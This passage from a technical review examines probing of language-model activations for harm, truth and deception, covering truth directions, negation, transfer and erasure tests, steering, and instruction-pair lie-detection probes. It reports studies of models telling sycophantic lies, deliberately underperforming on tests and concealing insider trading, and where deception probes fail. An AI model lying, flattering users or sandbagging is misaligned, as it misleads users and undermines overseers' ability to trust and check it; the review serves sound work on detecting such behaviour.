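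The directions also change with depth. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) computed a self-harm direction at every layer of four small models. Directions from neighboring layers had average cosines of 0.76 to 0.92, but directions from the first third of a model had average cosines of only 0.14 to 0.38 with those from the last third. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports a mean cosine of 0.285 between a concept's directions at the start and end of the layers where it takes shape.

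A low cosine or a zero projection at one layer is weak evidence that a model keeps two kinds of harm apart, because later layers may combine them before the model answers. An experimenter should split the directions into shared parts and remainders at many layers, and check how each remainder affects the layers after it. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) recommends comparing two directions within each layer and then averaging the cosines, because averaging each direction across layers first can destroy the relationship between them.

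### Whether a remainder carries harm or only topic

The remainder for adult content could represent a kind of harm that the general vector misses, or sex as a subject. Matched pairs should cancel the subject, since both prompts share it. But one of Park and colleagues' pairs contrasts a pornographic screenplay with a romantic drama, and subtracting the second leaves explicit sexual content in the vector. Steering with that vector could make a model treat a recipe request as sexual. Because its training discouraged sexual content, the model may then answer that the request could cause harm. The reply-inversion task would give the same result whether the remainder represents harm or sex.

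A topic control would help separate category-specific harm from topic. A topic vector can be computed by subtracting activations on harmless prompts about other subjects from activations on harmless prompts about the category's subject, such as questions about sex education. Removing both this vector and the general harm direction from the category's harm vector leaves a remainder with less of the topic in it. If adding that remainder still raises harm judgments, and adding the topic vector alone doesn't, the case for a category-specific harm signal is much stronger. The harmless prompts can come from minimal rewrites of CatQA questions. *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (2024) used GPT-4 to make such rewrites, replacing a question about using disinformation to divide a society with a question about using information to unite it.

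Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, controlled topic more tightly in a study of unsafe tool use by AI agents, which are models that act by calling software tools. The two members of each pair had identical messages and actions and differed only in whether the tool's description was missing information. In most layers of two models, the direction for this difference had a cosine near zero with a direction for harmful content. Noise doesn't explain the low cosine, because each direction was stable, with split-half cosines of 0.81 in one model and 0.87 in the other. When they made the same edit to a tool that the agent never called, the direction separated the pairs at close to chance. The result is good evidence that different things people call unsafe can have unrelated directions. However, the unsafe member of each pair always had less information, so the direction may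 represent missing information more than danger, as might the direction for refusing incomplete requests.

### Political campaigning and financial advice as kinds of harm

Bhardwaj and colleagues took CatQA's categories from OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies, as compiled in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). That paper left out OpenAI's items on legal advice, health advice and high-risk government decisions, but kept those on political campaigning and tailored financial advice.

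A company may prohibit political uses of its model without regarding every instance as harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) reviews ten "political activities" prompts that an earlier benchmark labelled harmful under OpenAI's policy. It classes a candidate's request for persuasive phone scripts as borderline, and a question about targeting undecided voters with AI-generated messages as a clear violation if the model complies. Campaigns routinely target undecided voters, so the violation is mainly the use of OpenAI's product to do it.

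CatQA's own political questions are more plainly harmful, but mostly because they involve deception, such as fake accounts and deepfake advertisements. Its financial questions are less consistently harmful. One asks how to use tax loopholes to reduce taxes on retirement income, which may well be legal. Park and colleagues' example of a harmful financial prompt asks for a plan to put all of someone's savings into one meme stock, which is unwise but mainly endangers the person asking.

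The weak remainders for these two categories have at least two possible explanations. The model may not represent reckless investing or campaigning as harmful, in which case the remainder reflects only the topic. Or the harm in these questions may be ordinary deception, which the general vector already contains. The way CatQA divides harm makes the second explanation more likely. Four of the 11 categories in the general vector (economic harm, fraud, political campaigning and financial advice) deal largely with deceit or money. Subtracting the general vector would therefore remove much of the harm component from these four categories while leaving more of what is distinctive about hate and adult content, which is the pattern Park and colleagues found.

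An experimenter could test whether the ranking depends on how the policies divide harm by merging the four categories into one, giving every category equal weight in the general vector, and repeating the steering. If the remainder for fraud then raised harm judgments and the remainder for hate raised them less, the original ranking would partly reflect the policies' divisions. If the ranking stayed the same, it would be better evidence about the models. Agreement between the three models can't distinguish these possibilities because all three were tested with the same categories.

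## Testing whether truth has one direction

Truth is easier to label than harm because a fact such as Paris being in France doesn't depend on a company's usage policy, and an experimenter can write thousands of statements that a single word makes true or false. Researchers have therefore been running transfer, geometry and erasure tests on truth for longer than on refusal or harm. In most of these tests the experimenter writes the statements and the model only reads them, so the results are better evidence of how a model represents a true sentence than of whether it is lying.

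### Truth, probable text and negation

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave Meta's Llama 2 models short statements on one topic at a time, such as which country a city is in. To find which activations mattered, they took a prompt whose last statement falsely placed Chicago in Canada. They replaced its activations, one token and layer at a time, with those from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. Replacing activations at the end of the statement moved the model's answer toward "TRUE". In the 13B and 70B models, true and false statements also separated clearly at that position. Changing activations along the direction separating them could make a model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Difference-in-means directions affected the model's output more than directions from other probes.

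A direction that seems to represent truth could instead represent how probable a sentence is. In Llama 2 70B, the truth of statements about cities correlated at 0.85 with the probability the model assigned to them. When "not" was inserted into statements of this kind, the correlation was −0.63, because the model rates "France" the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that detects probability will therefore tend to classify true negated statements as false and false ones as true.

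Levinstein and Herrmann tested a classifier that Azaria and Mitchell had trained only on affirmative statements. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) reports that the classifier failed on negated versions of those statements, and that Levinstein and Herrmann concluded it had learned something that correlates with truth only in its training data.

Marks and Tegmark also found that in Llama 2 13B, true and false statements such as "x is larger than y" separated along one axis, and "x is smaller than y" statements separated along the same axis with the true and false sides reversed. In the 70B model, both kinds of statement separated in the same direction. In the 13B model, the directions separating true from false for statements about cities and for their negations were opposite in early layers, perpendicular in later ones and aligned later still.

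### The two-dimensional account

Bürger and colleagues explained these failures with an equation for the activation on a statement:

â = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the mean activation for the statement's topic. The number τ is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and p is +1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. The vector t_G, a general truth direction, points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The vector t_P, the polarity-sensitive direction, points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

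For affirmative statements, the difference between true and false is 2(t_G + t_P), and for negated ones it is 2(t_G − t_P). A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the sum, so half of what it learned can work against it on negated statements. If t_G and t_P are at right angles and have lengths G and P, the cosine between the affirmative and negated directions is

cos = (G² − P²) / (G² + P²)

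The two directions are opposed when P is larger than G, at right angles when P and G are equal, and increasingly aligned as G becomes larger than P. This matches the sequence that Marks and Tegmark observed.

The researchers fitted the two vectors by least squares at layer 12 of Llama 3 8B, using statements on six topics, including chemical symbols, inventors and Spanish vocabulary. Along t_G, true and false statements separated with an AUROC of 0.98, with affirmative and negated statements both included. Along t_P, the AUROC was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones.

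The good fit does not by itself show that truth has one direction. Any two vectors can be written as a sum and a difference of two others, so the equation would fit even if the model kept unrelated directions for affirmative and negated statements, and t_G would then be their average. Better evidence is that t_G also worked on topics left out of training, on statements joined by "and" or "or", and on German translations. A classifier built on this account and trained only on simple factual statements was 94% accurate at detecting lies that models told in more realistic scenarios.

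The account also depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured how much of the truth-related variance each vector explains at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 and t_G about 0.1. At layer 12, the one Bürger and colleagues had used, each explained about 0.33, and by layer 16 t_G explained more than t_P. If these shares are proportional to the squared lengths, the formula gives a cosine of about −0.58 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12. This fits the transfer results, in which probes trained on affirmative statements scored close to 0 on negated ones at layers 4 to 10 but generalized well from the middle layers on. The two-dimensional structure therefore seems to be a stage in the model's processing of a sentence.

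It depends on the model too. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about each of the six topics and tested them on the negated ones:

| Model | Topics with successful transfer, of six |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and instruct | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 5 |
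| Llama 3.1 70B, instruct | 6 |

They conclude that the failure Levinstein and Herrmann reported comes mainly from weaker models, which don't represent truth consistently, and less from the choice of probe. But they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, so a topic could pass with a probe barely better than chance. They also probed only one layer per model, layer 12 or 13 in the smaller ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, Poulis and colleagues found the two vectors equally strong at that depth. Repeating the comparison at later layers would show whether the two directions align later in the weaker models or not at all.

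The same study also tested truth probes on Llama 3.1 8B with random weights. Probes for true and false statements about animals scored between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the trained model, so the truth score is unlikely to come from vocabulary, at least on that dataset. Harm probes failed this kind of control because they scored well even on a nearly untrained model.

### Five types of truth and two kinds of lie

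Ying and colleagues widened the test from sentence forms to types of truth. They wrote about 1,200 statements each for four types and adapted 4,000 short samples from an existing ethics dataset for a fifth:

| Type | Example of a true statement |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
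| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly |
| Ethical | A correct verdict on whether an action is wrong |

The researchers added two kinds of lie. To collect sycophantic lies, which please the user, they first asked Llama 3.3 70B science and mathematics questions to establish what it believed. They then asked again with a biography of an expert user who favored an answer, and kept the cases in which the model switched to that answer. In the matching honest cases, the same expert favored the model's original answer. The model therefore agrees with the user in both sets of cases, but contradicts its earlier answer only in the sycophantic ones.

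To create expectation-inverted lies, the researchers placed true and false statements after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. Because the user would then expect falsehoods, the researchers labelled the true statements as the lies. They also used three earlier honesty benchmarks, on insider trading, deliberate underperformance and role-play, for a total of ten datasets.

The results form a transfer matrix, a grid in which each row is a training set and each column a test set. The diagonal holds each probe's score on its own kind of data. A score near 0.5 off the diagonal means that the probe found nothing usable, while a score well below 0.5 means that the probe found a signal with the opposite sign. The main entries for Llama 3.3 70B were:

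| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any dataset | The same dataset | Above 0.95 |
| Definitional | Empirical | 0.99 |
| The five truth types | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lies | About 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lies | Definitional | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lies | The five truth types | About 0.28 |
| All ten datasets together | Each dataset | Close to the best single-dataset probe |

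Transfer among the five types was strong, but the wording of the false statements may have helped. For four types, the researchers had a language model produce false statements by negating or altering true ones, sometimes by adding "not" or "no". A probe that had learned to associate those words with falsehood would transfer among these four types. It would transfer less well to the ethical type, where "not" appears in one of the two possible verdicts. Transfer to that type also worked, so negation words are unlikely to explain the whole result, but the comparison should include a classifier that sees only the text.

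Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, gives a way to use such a baseline:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score that simple features of the input achieve, and the ceiling is the best score the whole input allows. If word counts reach an AUROC of 0.70 on a transfer test with a ceiling of 1.0, a probe that scores 0.80 has covered only a third of the range between floor and ceiling. Garg, an independent researcher, applied a floor of this kind to four influential probing studies, one of them on truth. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the input text largely explained the results behind others.

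The 0.28 is consistent with the model representing literal truth regardless of its instructions, because a probe trained with reversed labels would then learn the truth direction with its sign flipped and score below chance on ordinary statements. By the same reasoning, an ordinary truth probe should score near 0 on expectation-inverted lies if it detects only literal truth, and near 1 if it detects only compliance with the user's expectation. The observed score is 0.55, so either the probes mix the two signals or the instruction changes the activations so much that the direction no longer applies.

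The data don't fully rule out that the truth probe nearly failed on sycophantic lies because the model believed those answers. Llama switched its answer in only 8.5% of cases, and did so more often when it was less confident. If the model is unsure and the prompt says that a Stanford physicist thinks the answer is D, it might come to represent D as true, and a truth probe would then be right to score D as honest. The result was about the same when the researchers used only questions that the model had first answered correctly, but it may have been unsure of those answers too. Asking the model again after the exchange, without the biography, wouldn't settle this, because that would also remove the physicist's claim. Asking each question repeatedly beforehand, as other tests of lying have done, would be a better check.

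### What a successful pooled probe shows

Training on all ten datasets together produced a probe that worked on each of them. Ying and colleagues infer that a general truth direction exists and that probes trained on one type fail to find it. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from smaller models. Its correctness probes trained on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets. Training on several datasets raised the transfer scores by 23 to 42 percentage points in three instruction-tuned models, but by at most about 5 points in the older GPT-2 models. The paper attributes the poor transfer to a direction that is present but differs from the one the TruthfulQA probes learned.

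A toy case shows why a successful pooled probe isn't enough for this inference. Suppose that truth shifts activations by 2 units along the first axis for one type of statement and by 2 units along the second axis for another. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 on every axis. With normally distributed noise, a probe's AUROC is

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where d is the distance between the true and false averages along the probe's direction, in units of noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Each type's own probe has d = 2 and scores Φ(1.41) = 0.92. On the other type, it has d = 0 and scores 0.50. The pooled probe points halfway between the axes, where each type has d = 2/√2 = 1.41, so it scores Φ(1) = 0.84 on both. It works on both types although they have nothing in common.

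The same formula gives the scores for two types that share part or all of their direction. In the middle column, half of each direction's squared length is shared, so the cosine between the two is 0.5:

| Test | Nothing shared | Half shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A type's own probe, on that type | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| The same probe, on the other type | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| A pooled probe, on either of its training types | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
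| The pooled probe, on a third type built the same way | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| A new probe for one type, after removing the other type's direction | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.50 |

The pooled score differs little across the three cases, and even less when the types are easy to classify. For example, with three unrelated directions and a shift of 6 units along each, every type's own probe scores almost exactly 1 and the pooled probe scores 0.99.

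The five truth types share a direction, or at least probes trained on one type detect something that also marks truth in another. A probe trained on definitional statements reaches an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones, which would be impossible in the case described in the first column of the table. The evidence that the two kinds of lie share this direction is much weaker. Probes trained without lies score about 0.55 on them, close to what unrelated directions would give, and the pooled probe could have succeeded by adding separate directions together.

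The remaining claim is that one weighted sum of activations can separate true from false, or honest from dishonest, in all ten datasets. This is useful for monitoring those ten kinds of data, but it doesn't establish that the model has a common component for them or that the probe will work on an eleventh kind. Ying and colleagues allow that there may be no common component, suggesting in their discussion that general directions may be superpositions of specific ones.

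The decisive test, shown in the fourth row of the table, is to train on all the types except one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each type. Only a gain on a type absent from the training mix is evidence of a shared component. The evidence for t_G from new topics and sentence forms is of this kind, so it is stronger than the fit of the equation.

### The angle between two truth probes

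In 2025, Azizian and colleagues reported that truth directions from different tasks are nearly orthogonal, and took this as evidence against a common direction. Ying and colleagues also found plain cosines near zero for most pairs of datasets, including pairs with excellent transfer. Across Azizian and colleagues' tasks, the cosine correlated with transfer at only 0.59, so it accounted for about 35% of the variation in transfer.

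Probes trained on two datasets can have perpendicular weights even when truth shifts the activations in exactly the same way in both. Suppose that truth adds (1, 0) in each dataset, but that activations also vary widely in a direction unrelated to truth, which is (1, 1) in the first dataset and (1, −1) in the second. The best probe avoids that variation, so it points along (1, −1) for the first dataset and (1, 1) for the second. The cosine between the probes is 0 and neither transfers to the other dataset, yet the difference in means between true and false statements is (1, 0) in both. An experimenter who reports the angle between two probes should also report the angle between the two differences in means.

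Ying and colleagues instead use the covariance-weighted (Mahalanobis) cosine, which is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test examples. Activations in the 70B model have 8,192 entries but vary along fewer than 200 effective dimensions, so differences between the probes in the other dimensions lower the plain cosine without affecting any score.

On the real datasets, the weighted cosine predicted transfer much better than the plain cosine. In simulations with five kinds of synthetic data, it accounted for 96 to 99.9% of the variation in transfer, compared with 1 to 55% for the plain cosine. Part of this success follows from how the measure is defined. When the test dataset's own probe is nearly perfect, its scores almost match the labels, so a correlation with its scores is nearly a correlation with the labels. The measure explains why a probe transfers, but it can't forecast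 transfer to an unlabelled dataset. Computing it requires a probe trained on that dataset's labels, and anyone who has those labels can measure transfer directly.

### Erasing one type of truth

To find out what the types of truth share, Ying and colleagues used two methods of concept erasure. Iterative nullspace projection trains a probe, removes its direction from the activations, trains another probe on what is left, and repeats. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) makes the smallest change to the activations that prevents any linear probe from recovering a given label.

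With the first method, they trained on all the datasets at once and extracted five directions at right angles to one another, all with high accuracy across datasets. The first ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading. They then removed these and others shared by groups of datasets, and extracted further directions from one dataset at a time. The new directions were accurate on their own dataset and close to chance on the rest. (The paper's text and captions disagree on how many directions went in the earlier step, with counts from 4 to 22.)

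If the single-dataset directions track truth, they show that truth has type-specific signals. But a quirk in how one dataset was written would produce the same pattern, with high accuracy on that dataset and chance accuracy on the others. The five pooled directions are also weak evidence about whether the types share a signal. In the toy case, removing the pooled direction leaves a second pooled probe at chance whether or not the types share anything, because the remaining signals for the two types point in opposite directions. The number of pooled directions an experimenter can extract from real activations therefore depends partly on how unevenly the noise spreads across dimensions.

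In a more informative test, the researchers used LEACE to erase the label of one truth type, such as fictional, and then retrained probes on every other dataset. Scores on the erased type fell to chance. Probes for the other types stayed essentially perfect on their own data, which rules out a single direction that carries truth for all types (the last column of the table). These probes still transferred to some types but failed completely on others, depending on both the erased type and the training type.

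Easy datasets hide large losses, so scores that stay near-perfect after erasure don't show how much the types of truth share. If truth shifts activations by 8 units and two types have a cosine of 0.9, removing one type's direction leaves the other with a shift of 3.5 units and an AUROC of 0.99. The pattern of transfer between datasets after erasure avoids this ceiling. The researchers searched for the smallest set of shared subspaces that would reproduce all the transfer scores, before and after erasure. The largest subspaces were each shared by three to six datasets, rather than by all of them or used by only one. The sizes are rough because the model adds up AUROC contributions as if they had no upper limit, but partial overlap explains the uneven failures better than a single shared direction or entirely separate ones.

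### Harder statements and different prompts

The types of truth so far are all things a model can look up. Poulis and colleagues added statements that a model has to work out, and arranged them by the number of steps:

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| One fact with negation | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. |
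| Counting over two, five or six cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| Arithmetic with one, two or three operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48. |

In Llama 3.1 8B, probes for the lookup tasks were nearly perfect from the early or middle layers, while probes for arithmetic and for longer counts became useful only in much later layers. A probe trained on statements about two cities scored 0.57 on statements about five cities, while a probe trained on five-city statements scored 0.82. The score dropped as soon as the list reached three cities. With two cities, the model can check whether both are in the country without counting.

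These failures may reflect the model's limits in arithmetic more than how it represents truth. The researchers labeled statements by whether they were correct, but didn't check whether the model could tell. If Llama can't count the German cities in a list, it has no belief about the number for a probe to detect. Harder statements are also longer, so length could contribute to the failures. Experimenters should first check what the model believes, as they should when studying lies.

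Asking about a statement changed the directions, even though the statement was the same. The researchers compared probes on bare statements with probes on statements preceded by "Is the following correct?" and followed by "Answer:". For the lookup tasks, the bare-statement and question directions were almost orthogonal, but probes from differently worded questions were closely aligned. When the researchers kept the question and dropped the final "Answer", the direction was again close to the one for bare statements. Replacing the question with a meaningless line of the same length also shifted the direction, though less. The change therefore comes partly from reading the activation where the model is about to reply. The same problem arises when comparing harm at the end of an instruction with refusal at the end of a prompt.

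Asking the model to assess a statement also improved transfer between some tasks. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred weakly to the lookup tasks when the prompt contained only the statement, but scored 0.96 on average when the prompt also asked for an assessment. The study covers four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, and larger models may separate the harder statements better.

A probe trained on text from a different setting can also outperform one trained on the test dataset's own kind of text. Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements and tested them on multiple-choice exam questions in Llama 3.1 8B. These probes generally did better than probes trained on the exam questions. The score of a dataset's own probe is therefore only a rough ceiling, and comparing it with the transfer score can overstate or understate how much of a truth representation the two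 settings share. As a practical test, the researchers used a statement-trained probe to filter the model's answers to trivia questions. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were correct, compared with 55% of all answers.

### True, false and neither

All these probes assume that a statement is either true or false to the model. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added statements that a model can't know anything about because they describe invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". In 16 open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, probes trained only on true and false statements often classified the invented ones as true or false with high confidence.

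They then trained one probe to separate true statements from everything else, another for false statements and a third for statements that were neither. If truth and falsehood were opposite ends of one axis, the first two directions would have a cosine of −1. The two directions were less opposed than that in every dataset. The effective rank of such a pair is 1 if the directions are exact opposites and 2 if they are perpendicular and of equal length. It was 1.93 for the probe that generalized best.

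The third class alone can produce this result. Suppose that true, false and unknown statements have average activations of (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 2). True and false are exact opposites, but the direction from the average of the other two classes to true is (1.5, −1), and the corresponding direction to false is (−1.5, −1), so their cosine is −0.38. The finding is good evidence that models represent unknown statements apart from true and false ones, but weaker evidence that truth and falsehood are asymmetrical. Comparing the difference in means between true and false statements with the direction from each to unknown statements would distinguish the two claims.

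The "neither" signal may also capture less than its name suggests. All its examples contain invented names, and a model can recognize an unfamiliar name without assessing the sentence. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their synthetic statements need validation against more natural cases, such as events after a model's training data ends.

When someone uses a truth probe to detect lies, a score in the middle can mean that the model is unsure, that the statement falls outside what it knows, or that the probe doesn't work on that kind of text.

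### Truth before and after chat training

A base model has learned only to predict text. Post-training then turns it into a chat model that follows instructions and satisfies users. Ying and colleagues compared the two by training probes on the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements and testing them on sycophantic lies:

| Model | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |
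| Llama 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The probes' directions were also more similar in the base models. Post-training seems to move the representations of sycophantic lies away from those of other falsehoods, and the researchers suggest that this may help explain why chat models flatter users more than base models do. They didn't test this explanation by changing the geometry and measuring the effect on behavior. Two Qwen models of 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same gap, but only when the researchers applied a much stronger penalty on large probe weights, so the gap in those models could partly reflect how the probes were trained.

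In base models, probes trained without any sycophantic lies still detect them with an AUROC of 0.74. That is well above what unrelated directions give, so some of the truth signal extends to these lies. In chat models, the shared part is small. A pooled probe that works equally well in both would hide this change, so tracking it requires measuring transfer.

### Steering along general and specific directions

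Marks and Tegmark had shown that a direction from simple statements can change whether a model treats a statement as true. Whether general or specific directions do this better is a separate question, which Ying and colleagues tested on Llama 3.1 8B with 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same kind, for instance one person's name with another's. They added a direction at layer 15 and measured the change in

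log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

The type-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. With natural logarithms, these changes raised the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5% and lowered them by about 7%, respectively. On the questions where the model was already most confident, the changes were about +0.10 and −0.11. On the questions it was getting wrong, they were close to zero. Steering therefore strengthened answers the model already favored and rarely changed which one it preferred.

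The specific directions worked mainly by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one. The choice of test may partly explain this, because the questions were factual and most of the specific directions came from factual statements, whereas the general direction also drew on the sycophancy data. The direction specific to sycophantic lies did more damage than the general one. A general direction that is merely the sum of separate ones would behave this way, because steering along it also steers along the parts irrelevant to the task.

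The effects are small, and the experiment as described has no comparison with random directions of the same length, so some of the difference could come from disturbing the model in any direction. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad included a similar control in their steering test. They compared how much a push along a truth direction changed the probability of a statement's correct ending with how much it changed the probability of a random ending of the same length. The difference, in units of the unexplained variation, was 0.44 for their own direction, 0.41 for the one from Bürger and colleagues' method and 0.16 for a difference in means. So a direction fitted to both affirmative and negated statements can have a clear causal effect. Ying and colleagues fitted their general direction to a broader mix of truth types, sycophantic lies and factual statements from earlier work, and it may have done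 worse because the pooled types had less in common.

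## Testing whether deception has one direction

Whether a sentence deceives depends on what the speaker believes and what the listener expects, as well as on whether the sentence is true. A deception probe can therefore go wrong in more ways than a truth probe. In particular, a probe that seems to detect deception may detect only an instruction to deceive.

### What "deception" includes

People use the word for several behaviors that need not occur together:

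| Behavior | What defines it | Why it can occur without the others |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | The answer is wrong | The model may have made an honest mistake |
| Lie | The model says something it believes is false | In a bluffing game, the listener may expect it |
| Intent to mislead | The answer serves to create a false belief | Every sentence can be true |
| Concealment | The answer leaves out something the listener needs | The model may say nothing false |
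| Role-play | A character says false things | A user who asked for fiction is not misled |
| Deliberate underperformance (sandbagging) | The model does worse on a test than it can | It makes no claim about its ability |

When a model is told to lie and does so, its statement is false and contradicts the model's belief, and the model is also following an instruction and often playing a role. A probe trained on such examples could respond to any of these properties.

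Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separated lying from error by asking a model what it believes and then pressuring it to say something else. Larger models gave more accurate answers but were not more honest. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) summarizes the benchmark's six kinds of pressure. The model may have to misstate widely known facts, misstate facts given privately in its prompt, repeat a falsehood it has already told, invent statistics, continue a false draft or write disinformation, though the last two are writing tasks as much as lies.

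Role-play makes it hard to define a lie. If a model speaks as a flat-earther and says that the Earth is flat, whether it is stating something it believes is false depends on whether the model's belief or the character's counts. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) defines a lie relative to what the model says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. By this definition the flat-earther's answer is a lie, even if the user requested the character. The definition is reasonable for safety, since the answer may misinform a reader whether or not the character was requested, but an experimenter interested in intent to mislead would label the same answer differently.

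### Probes built from pairs of instructions

In early 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced the instruction-pair probe, which many later studies extend or test. They train it to distinguish factual statements in the model's replies that follow a prompt to pretend to be honest from those that follow a prompt to pretend to be deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues leave out the last five tokens of each reply so that the statement stops before the word that makes it true or false, such as "largest".

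If an activation is roughly the sum of a part for the fact and a part for the prompt, the fact cancels in the difference of means:

r = v(deceptive prompt) − v(honest prompt)

This keeps the topic out of the direction, but the direction still includes everything else that differs between the two prompts. That could be an intention to mislead, a fictional character or the expectation that the sentence will end falsely.

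In the first tests, a probe trained on these simple statements scored above 0.96 on much richer scenarios, including one in which a model conceals insider trading and another in which it deliberately fails a test. The probe also flagged some honest answers as deceptive.

### Two thousand probes and ten datasets

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes, varying the prompt pair, the factual statements, the tokens and the layer. In Gemma 2 9B, the choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the factual statements and 0.6% for the tokens. In Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt pair explained 71.0%. They conclude that the probes detect intent rather than content. But the design already cancels out the facts, so the factual statements should explain little of the variance whatever the probes detect.

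They then compared prompt pairs for 16 types of deception, taken from a 1991 taxonomy that includes white lies, bluffs, concealment and forgery. They also tried 34 other ways of wording the contrast between honesty and dishonesty. Across ten datasets, the results on Gemma were:

| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| The original prompt pair | 0.689 |
| The single probe that did best on a small validation set | 0.721 |
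| The best taxonomy probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

The differences between datasets were much larger than the differences between these averages:

| Dataset | Original prompt pair | Best taxonomy probe |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game (Liars' Bench): the prompt tells the model to lie | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Disinformation (MASK) | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeating an earlier falsehood (MASK) | 0.565 | 0.727 |
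| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Known facts under pressure (MASK) | 0.374 | 0.697 |

In 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues built Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and deceptive answers in six scenarios. The original probe did best when the model was explicitly instructed to lie, the scenario most like its training data. It scored 0.518 on underperformance, far below the score above 0.96 that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for that behavior. They tested a different model, so a high score on one model doesn't guarantee a high score on another.

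The 0.797 is an after-the-fact maximum. The researchers ran every taxonomy probe on a dataset and reported the best, which an operator who doesn't yet know which answers are lies could not do. The best of many scores is also high partly by luck. For a probe with no signal, tested on m lies and n honest answers, the standard deviation of the AUROC is

SD = √((m + n + 1) / (12mn))

The smallest dataset has 27 examples of each class, so a useless probe's score has a standard deviation of 0.079, and the best of 16 independent useless probes would score about 0.64 on average. On the underperformance data, with 127 and 74 examples, the best would score about 0.57. The actual best scores of 0.657 and 0.697 are higher than luck alone would produce in datasets of that size, but part of the gain over the original probe is probably luck. On each of the ten datasets, at least one taxonomy probe beat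 the original. This is weak evidence that the taxonomy probes are better, because it would happen about 55% of the time if all 17 probes were equally good and independent.

To check whether the probe rankings were luck, the researchers chose the best of 16 probes on half of each dataset and ranked all 16 on the other half. The chosen probe came first 45% of the time, against 6% by chance, and in the top three 67% of the time. The choice was stable for known facts under pressure but unstable for repeated falsehoods. The rankings are therefore partly real. The chosen probe's AUROC on the other half would be a fairer figure than 0.797.

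In a test on synthetic data, the researchers chose each probe in advance. They generated a dataset for each of the 16 types of deception and tested the probe meant for that type. The matched probe ranked in the top three on 8 of the 16 datasets, compared with three expected by chance, and beat the original probe on 12. So knowing the type of deception in advance does help. But many probes did well on evasion, hoaxes and forgery, and the researchers accept that the probes partly detect a shared signal. In these datasets, as in training, the model was also following an instruction to deceive, so the test doesn't show that a matched probe would detect a lie the model told without being instructed to.

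The probes' scores also correlated in ways the taxonomy would not predict. Those for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies had an average correlation of 0.85, and only the probe for counterfeit evidence was not closely correlated with any other. The prompts seem to produce only a few distinct directions, not 16. The study does not show how well a single direction could detect deception, because its "universal" probe came from one prompt pair. A probe trained on many types might do better, although, as with truth, that would not prove that the types share a component.

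### Why a probe can score below 0.5

An AUROC of 0.374 means that honest answers tended to score as more deceptive than lies. In one of Natarajan and colleagues' examples, the prompt gives the model the role of a Boeing spokesperson, and an airline executive asks whether the company knew about software problems before two crashes. The original probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive, while a probe for overt lies scored it correctly. The AUROC may be low because the original probe gives high deception scores to answers that depart from what the role requires.

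*The Truth Was Never Gone* shows how training data can cause such a reversal. In its game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials the true answer and the prescribed answer are identical, so a probe trained only on those trials could be measuring either one. On rival trials they are opposites, and for any probe trained on ally trials

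AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

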